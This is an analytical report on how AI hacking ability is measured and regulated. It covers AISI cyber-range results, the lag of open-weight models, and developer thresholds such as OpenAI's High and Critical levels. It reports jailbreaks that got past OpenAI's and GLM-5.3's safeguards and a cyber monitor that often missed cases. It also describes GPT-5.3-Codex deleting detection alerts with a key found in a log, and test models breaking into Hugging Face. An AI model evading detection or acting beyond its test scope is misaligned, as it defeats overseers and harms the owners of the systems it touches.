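Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly in hours. Its testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained tasks, then find the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a "time horizon" of 16 minutes. If the best models' horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

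2^(t/d).

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would make it nearly three times as long after a year. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon nearly six times as long after a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

Other measurements are similar. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, based on a study by Lyptus Research with ten security professionals.

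AISI's figures are least reliable for the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't be used to measure that model's limit. The trend before Mythos is more reliable, since leaving out any one model keeps the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

All of these trends, though, plot ability against time rather than data or compute. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. Hacking ability jumped at about the same time, which fits the idea that better prediction brings better hacking. But developers were also improving their post-training and algorithms in those months, and a trend over time can't separate these causes.

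### Simulated networks

Attacking AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, is closer to a real intrusion. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

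The Mythos results came from a newer version than the one AISI tested first. No earlier model, including that first version, had completed Cooling Tower. Versions of one model normally share most of their pre-training, so a definition based on the size of the training data would probably not have distinguished them.

The designers of these networks had planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder enterprise network, Zero Energy, that had passed a security design review and had "no intentionally planted route to compromise". GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost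 about $50 in computing.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: no security team was watching the network, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team matters most for a real company, where a noisy intruder might be caught in less than five hours.

A jump from no successes to 11 also looks more sudden than the underlying change, because moderate improvements at each step compound over a long attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm whose hacking tests several AI developers use, compared the same two models on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

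More training data can also raise a score without making the model better at hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was concerned about contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still produced full exploits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two zero-days during the test. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but anyone who compares a newly trained model with an older one on a public test should expect it to explain some of the difference.

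### Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. CAISI (2026) calls the results preliminary. The testers used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models.

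| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models, and it was the best of them in these tests. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the leader in June. It scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. Despite its size, Kimi K3 did not come close to the leading closed models. Total parameter counts alone would have given little indication of the zeros in the second row.

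This ranking is weaker evidence against scale than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models. If their models are even larger, or were trained with much more compute, scale would predict the same ranking.

The assessment also shows how much the choice of test affects which models count as frontier. A rule that covered any model able to complete The Last Ones once in ten attempts would include Kimi K3. A rule based on full exploits would exclude it, along with any model that is good at moving through a badly defended network but poor at exploiting browsers, even though the first skill would be the greater threat to most hospitals.

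*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that the testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the comparison does not reflect the versions customers get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The practical gap for a criminal choosing between tools was therefore smaller than the table suggests.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

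In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated the lag directly by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model it most resembles. GLM-5.2 had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for an expert with ten years' experience. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

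Epoch AI's estimate in October 2026 was at the upper end of that range. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The score comes from Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, so the score is a weaker measure of how well a model finds flaws.

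These estimates could also test the claim that hacking ability comes with general ability. If it does, an open model should be equally far behind in both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of four months since January 2026, which suggests that open models are further behind in hacking. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, whose general abilities resembled those of a model from December 2025 and whose hacking resembled that of one from February 2026. The general lag may also be longer than four months, since a forum post, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two. Judging by these figures, general ability is a rough guide to hacking ability that could be a couple of months out in either direction.

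The lag has stayed about the same as models have become more capable. In December 2026 AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these networks Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. That difference is well within chance. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model completed Zero Energy, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

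A fixed size threshold is less useful when smaller models soon catch up with larger ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year or less. If hacking follows the same pattern, which these tests have not established, models with the abilities that alarmed security agencies in April 2026 could run on a home computer not long after April 2027.

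### A specialised system that beat general models

The main numbers on the other side come from people with a stake in the results. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* lists a SuperIntel address for every author, and SuperIntel built two of the eight models tested. The company benefits from a finding that general models are unready for security work and that specialised ones are the answer.

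The other six were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the models had to find 118 known flaws in five web applications without seeing the source code. With only a prompt and their ordinary abilities, the general models found 4% to 8% of the flaws. With professional security tools, they found 10% to 19%. Agents that had the same tools and followed a professional tester's method found more than 50%.

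The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the paper reports it as a detection rate for each family of flaws rather than as a share of all 118. Refusals also lowered the general scores. GPT-5.4 declined to continue in two or three runs out of five, which reflects its safeguards rather than its skill.

Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss easily. The agents that followed the method did not need a SuperIntel model, which weakens SuperIntel's own case. The researchers also ran them on Claude and on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

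SuperIntel's models did better in a second test, in which each model read single functions of source code and decided whether they were flawed. SuperIntel's defensive model is a modified version of an open model with 80 billion parameters, and it runs on one chip. It raised a false alarm on 9.7% of the sound functions, compared with 15% to 46% for the general models. Its F1 score, a combined measure of catching flaws and avoiding false alarms where 1 is perfect, was 0.873. OpenAI's Codex 5.3, a general model not built for the task, came close with 0.833.

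### Small models and the search for the right code

Some security models are much smaller. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B has eight billion parameters. Cisco made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 further on security text, and on some tests of security knowledge it matched a version of Llama 3.1 almost nine times its size. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Kimi K2. By the usual formula that comes to

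6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

about a fourteenth of the European threshold. Foundation-Sec-8B is thus an "internet-scale" model by data and a small one by compute. Its good scores are for questions about threats and weaknesses, which help an analyst but are a long way from twenty hours' work inside someone else's network.

After Mythos Preview was announced, the security start-up AISLE showed small open models code in which Mythos had found flaws. According to Epoch AI, AISLE claims that some of these models could recognise several of the flaws. If so, a model does not have to be among the largest to recognise such flaws.

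However, someone had already pointed the models to the right code, and finding that code is most of the work. SuperIntel's error rates show that a model that does very well on selected code can be nearly useless on a whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five contain a serious flaw. SuperIntel's defensive model, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%, would probably flag four of the five, along with about 970 sound functions. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be right, compared with nine in ten in the benchmark, where about half of the functions were flawed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a false alarm rate of 43%, would flag about 4,300 sound functions.

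The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same outside the benchmark and that nobody uses software to check the alarms. A model that can build exploits can check some alarms itself by trying to exploit each suspected flaw. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some users of Mythos Preview saw few false alarms. The leading models are furthest ahead in exploitation, so this skill also makes them better at searching for flaws.

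AISLE's point still holds in a narrower form. Many defenders can search in parallel, and a defender who already suspects a particular part of a program may do well with a small, cheap model. Results from curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, also suggest that Mythos was not far ahead at finding flaws. After other AI tools had scanned the code, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it performed at a more advanced level than those tools.

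### Separating the model from tools and running time

AISI's comparisons isolate the effect of the model reasonably well, because AISI gives every model the same simple tools and token limit. On The Last Ones, the average result ranged from step 11 for GLM-5.2 to step 28.5 for the best American models, so differences between the models themselves have a large effect.

Z.ai's GLM models provide the clearest evidence that cyber capability can improve without a larger base model. In July, GLM-5.2 scored below Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. By September, GLM-5.3 had overtaken Kimi K3 to become the most cyber-capable open-weight model, in CAISI's judgement as cited in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model, without a new pre-training run, and attributes all of the improvement to post-training,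 according to the company's announcement as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

Z.ai described the hacking ability as emergent. That description calls for some caution, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company set out to build a better coding agent but also deliberately added data and training environments. Post-training uses compute, so a compute total that includes it would have risen, while a count of pre-training data would not have changed.

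The kind of data seems to matter as well as the amount. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that performance fell sharply in the phases for which the models had little training data, such as reverse engineering. Training on many more ordinary web pages would presumably do little to fix that weakness.

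SuperIntel has the best evidence on tools. It found a modest gain from professional tools alone and a large one from a method for using them. This gives some support to the Australian Signals Directorate's view that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, goes further and says that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk", although Booz Allen sells cyber services and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. AISI agrees at least that testing models with its own simple tools understates what they can do.

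The third factor is the computing power a model uses while it works. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that results rose log-linearly with this compute, so each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same improvement, with no sign of levelling off. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, five times as many tokens lengthened the time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, developers would need about ten months to achieve the same gain.

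An attacker can also spend money on more attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts reflects its true success rate, it would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of completing The Last Ones. A model that succeeds six times in ten would need only three. On an undefended network, the weaker model only costs more to use, but on a network with working alarms, its first few failures might reveal the attacker.

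Repeating an attempt helps only when failure is partly due to chance. AISI estimated that a full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But if DeepSeek's model lacks a skill that one of the steps requires, it could fail at that step in all 70 runs.

Outside the simulated networks, GLM-5.3 succeeded against one browser and failed against another, with similar effort spent on each. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes using the model to build working exploits for six successive releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 of compute each. The researchers had first spent much of a budget of more than $100,000 on preparing the environment and running preliminary tests. They then spent around $100,000 on Chrome without producing a working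 exploit.

Spending also makes the best-known evidence for Mythos harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its partners' searches, which meant that many more people were looking for flaws, with far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos is about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, but is uncertain about its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget.

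The three factors also affect one another. AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits, presumably because a weak model gets stuck and wastes the extra tokens. An attacker with a better model therefore gets more from each dollar spent at run time, and part of the apparent effect of running time is due to the model.

### Which systems a scale definition would catch

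On this evidence, scale is a fairly good guide to where a new hacking ability will first appear. The first models to complete Cooling Tower and Zero Energy were general-purpose models from two of the best-funded developers. AISI mostly tests models of that kind, so its results can't rule out that a small specialised model would have succeeded too, but SuperIntel's and AISLE's results fall far short of showing this.

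A definition by scale could catch such models before anyone tests them, provided the threshold is low enough. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Kimi K2, the model would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 56 billion active parameters. That is plausible, since Kimi K2 has 32 billion. To pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Kimi K3 would need about 560 billion active parameters, or a fifth of its total, while Kimi K2 uses only about 3% of its parameters at a time. California's law would therefore very probably miss Kimi K3, even though the model can attack a small, weakly defended company network without help. Europe's law might or might not include it.

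SuperIntel's specialised models would probably fall below both compute thresholds. Even if all 80 billion parameters were active and the original developer had used 15 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure would stay the same if a testing method multiplied the number of flaws an agent finds, or if a criminal paid for five times as many tokens when running the model.

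Omitting improvements made after pre-training is more serious, because they affect the most capable models as well as the small ones. A regulator who classified GLM-5.2 in June by the size of its training data would have had no reason to look again in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Ament and colleagues, who don't work for Anthropic, met no refusals.

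A scale threshold is therefore useful to defenders mostly as an early warning. It identifies the few developers whose next model is most likely to do something new. AISI estimates that anyone can download a model with similar abilities four to seven months later. After that, the threshold is little help in determining which attackers have those abilities.

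## Where do AI developers draw the line for cyber capability?

AI companies use "frontier" loosely, usually for their newest and best models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main document on severe risks, covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but does not define "frontier". OpenAI is much more precise about the capabilities that require it to add safeguards or delay a release.

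These lines are capability thresholds for sorting models that a company already calls frontier. They don't define the word "frontier". A model can be frontier AI without reaching any of them, and until February 2026 no OpenAI model had reached one in cybersecurity. A model that has reached a threshold also stays above it when a better model comes out, whereas under a relative definition it could stop being frontier.

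### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The threshold in California's law is far lower, starting at more than 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI then sets two levels of hacking ability that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely.

A model reaches the first level, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then guard the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. For large-scale use inside the company, the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

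The second level, Critical, covers unprecedented threats. A model reaches it if, given tools but no human help, it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

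This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still includes tests for Critical cyber capability.

### How other developers word theirs

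The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds of the industry body's members as they stood in January 2026. Shortened, the others are:

| Developer | A model crosses the line if it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what other public tools allow |
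| Anthropic | Can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta (three separate lines) | Can break into a fully patched company network by itself; can find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders patch them; or can cause widespread economic damage through scams |
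| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill mount highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert develop new attacks on well-defended targets |

The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus around two dangers: a model that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that attacks without any human involvement. But the same model can cross one company's line and not another's. Suppose a model can break into a fully patched company network using stolen passwords and configuration mistakes, but never finds a new vulnerability. It would cross Meta's first line and probably OpenAI's High threshold, but not Amazon's. A model that finds new vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them, but can't navigate a network, could cross Amazon's line but would not cross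 Meta's first.

Google DeepMind's line is the hardest of these to test because it is based on expected harm. A tester can see whether a model breaks into a network, but expected harm also depends on how many people would attack, whom they would target and how well the victims would defend themselves. Several companies also rely on words such as "significant" or "meaningful" help, which their own industry body admits have no agreed meaning.

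Most of the lines concern attackers with little skill. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, expected skilled attackers to gain most from AI in finding and exploiting zero-days.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework that sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while crossing the red line means suspending development or deployment. In the laboratory's first round of tests, no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

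Capability thresholds have become the most common kind in these frameworks because they are a compromise between training compute, which is easier to measure but tracks risk less well, and direct estimates of risk, which are too uncertain to use reliably. The Forum suggests using compute to decide which models to examine, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. Bommasani and colleagues gave California similar advice about using compute as a first filter.

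### From a harm scenario to a decision

Because developers can't test directly for a catastrophe, they work backwards from one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies often start with the worst plausible outcomes, drawing on past attacks such as NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks worldwide in 2017. They then set out the steps an attacker would have to take and look for the ones that stop most attackers. For example, if few people can find new flaws in a well-defended operating system, developers would test whether a model can find them.

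OpenAI then runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker might manage the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a way to make the model perform better.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as tests by human experts. It then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision.

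### The first model treated as "High"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having reached High cyber capability, though the company had already been planning as though each new model could reach that level.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid notice. It chose one test for each skill.

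| Test | Skill | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench, real flaws in web applications | Consistency | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, simulated networks | End-to-end attacks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to break into a program or decode a message to recover a hidden piece of text. The set of puzzles was public, and the new model did no better on it than the old one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such tests can be contaminated, and that scores can be too high to show improvement.

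For CVE-Bench, the model had to find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 runs, so the gain from 87% to 90% amounts to about three more successful runs. Yet OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to count as High. If it based that judgment on CVE-Bench, a difference of about three runs determined whether a model needed the new safeguards.

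The simulated networks gave the clearest evidence of progress. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of the program, reverse-engineer it and use what it learned to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers supplied the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds only 10% of the time would pass such a test with probability

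1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81.

The 80% score therefore shows how many of the attacks the model could sometimes complete, and reveals little about how reliably it completed them.

One of the three failures is also debatable. The scenario required the model to avoid a network's detection system, but it set off too many alerts. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, and deleted them. OpenAI fixed this unintended weakness, and the model then failed. An intruder who did the same on a real network would have succeeded.

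Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex gave mixed results. The testing firm Irregular found that it solved 86% of simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it was slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.2-thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not classified as High, outperformed GPT-5.3-Codex in two of three categories, although Irregular ran GPT-5.2-thinking with different software.

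### How the safety margin worked

OpenAI considered passing all three of its tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. For instance, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model might pass and still fail against a real company. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out, so it treated the model as High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote less cautiously that the model "hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

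This margin guards against wrongly clearing a model that passes all the tests, but not against clearing a dangerous model that fails one. Under OpenAI's written definition, a model qualifies as High if it can automate either attacks or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. In practice, OpenAI treated a model as High only if it consistently did well on both.

OpenAI's reason was that past attackers had needed all three skills, but an attacker doesn't need to get them all from the same model. A criminal group with experienced intruders could run the operation itself and use the model only to find new exploits. The tests alone would have cleared a model that was very good at finding exploits but very poor at operating inside a network, because it would have failed the Cyber Range. The Safety Advisory Group also looks at other evidence, so it could still have identified the risk.

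### The safeguards that followed

Hacking skills serve both attack and defence. A software company finds flaws to repair in the same way a criminal finds flaws to exploit, so a developer can't remove the ability from a model without taking it away from defenders. The main alternative is to restrict who uses it and for what.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with ordinary security questions and to refuse requests such as writing malware or stealing credentials. A fast program checked whether each conversation concerned cybersecurity, and a slower model then judged how dangerous the content was. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says the system sent some high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Logged-in users could use the advanced abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits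 for defensive work.

The monitor was unreliable on difficult cases. In a test that OpenAI filled with borderline requests and earlier failures, the slower model caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. The false alarms delay the people who have to find the real attackers.

Testers also got past it. OpenAI's red team (people who attack a system to test it) spent 1,375 hours on earlier Codex models and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request that work across many forbidden tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop one for GPT-5.3-Codex. It worked on 78% of requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

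OpenAI nevertheless judged the remaining risk acceptable. It argued that such jailbreaks are hard to discover, that it could still detect and ban the people who use them, and that it would quickly fix any that became public. The argument about detection is the strongest, because 200 attempts at a forbidden request should attract attention. The argument about difficulty is weak, because OpenAI noticed that its more skilled testers found jailbreaks faster, and the groups capable of causing severe harm are likely to be skilled.

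### The missing safeguard

The framework's entry for High also calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses such a model widely inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. The group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and thereby California's law, which forbids developers from making misleading statements about their compliance.

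OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and promised to make this clearer. The text partly supports OpenAI's reading, since its description of the danger from a model acting on its own mentions long-range autonomy. But it lists the safeguard without that condition.

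Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on long-range autonomy, an ability for which the company said it had no robust tests and relied on substitutes. OpenAI monitored how staff used the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate protection against the risks of internal use.

The dispute became more serious in July, when news broke that unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the internal safeguards. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That conclusion reflects well on the public safeguards, but it also supports the critics, who had questioned the company's internal ones.

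### Reaching "Critical"

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 below Critical because the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in tests, could not attack well-defended targets from start to finish on their own. Its next major model, Astra, did much better. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability.

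On 1 September, after more evidence emerged, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a web page file, the attack escaped the protected area where browsers run such files and executed commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

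Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". Reaching the highest threshold had led OpenAI to postpone parts of Astra's development and release while it improved its protections, but did not prevent a public release. OpenAI limited advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and added monitors that could stop the model mid-task. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

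The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of having reached that level.

### Companies as their own judges

All of these decisions share a weakness, because the company that writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results also profits from the release. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure of the 2025 version but raised concerns about its thresholds, especially the one for hacking. The post argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

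Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether the added risk is meaningful.

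The companies reply that they publish their reasoning and let outsiders test it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes early access, and reported the jailbreak found by the British institute as well as Irregular's less impressive scores. The developers also know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that cybersecurity experts and policymakers should have a say in how much risk is acceptable. None of this gave an outsider the power to stop a release, although the EU's enforcement powers have since brought it closer to having that power.

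California's law also gives cautious companies some reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because a company can get into legal trouble for misdescribing how it follows the framework it publishes. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. It describes cyber offence partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A court would have trouble deciding when a model had done that.

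OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports both sides. The company applied the High safeguards without proof that they were necessary, even though this inconvenienced its customers somewhat. In the same document, it resolved an ambiguity about its internal use in its own favour, without needing any outsider to agree.

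## Can governments define a frontier model by its hacking ability?

The American government has tried to. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" solely by how good it is at hacking. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work in a similar way, but OpenAI published their wording. The government has kept its threshold secret, so outsiders can't tell which models are above it.

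### What the order requires

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that would assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers in that time.

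The departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security share this work, but the determination is up to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Director has to consult several other officials but doesn't need their agreement.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government could therefore have a model well before the public does. Anthropic similarly released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, but it chose them itself.

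This section of the order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that ignores the framework does not violate the order.

The order does not mention training data, parameters, training compute or generality. It refers to "AI models", so a small model that only writes exploits could be a covered frontier model, and so could an old open-weight model fine-tuned for hacking. The European Union's rules would probably not cover the small exploit-writing model.

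The order also does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack but produced no full browser exploits, so it could be above the threshold or far below it, depending on which skill the NSA chose and how high it set the threshold.

The order uses "frontier models" once without the word "covered", in the passage about licensing, and doesn't define that either, apparently on the assumption that readers know what a frontier model is.

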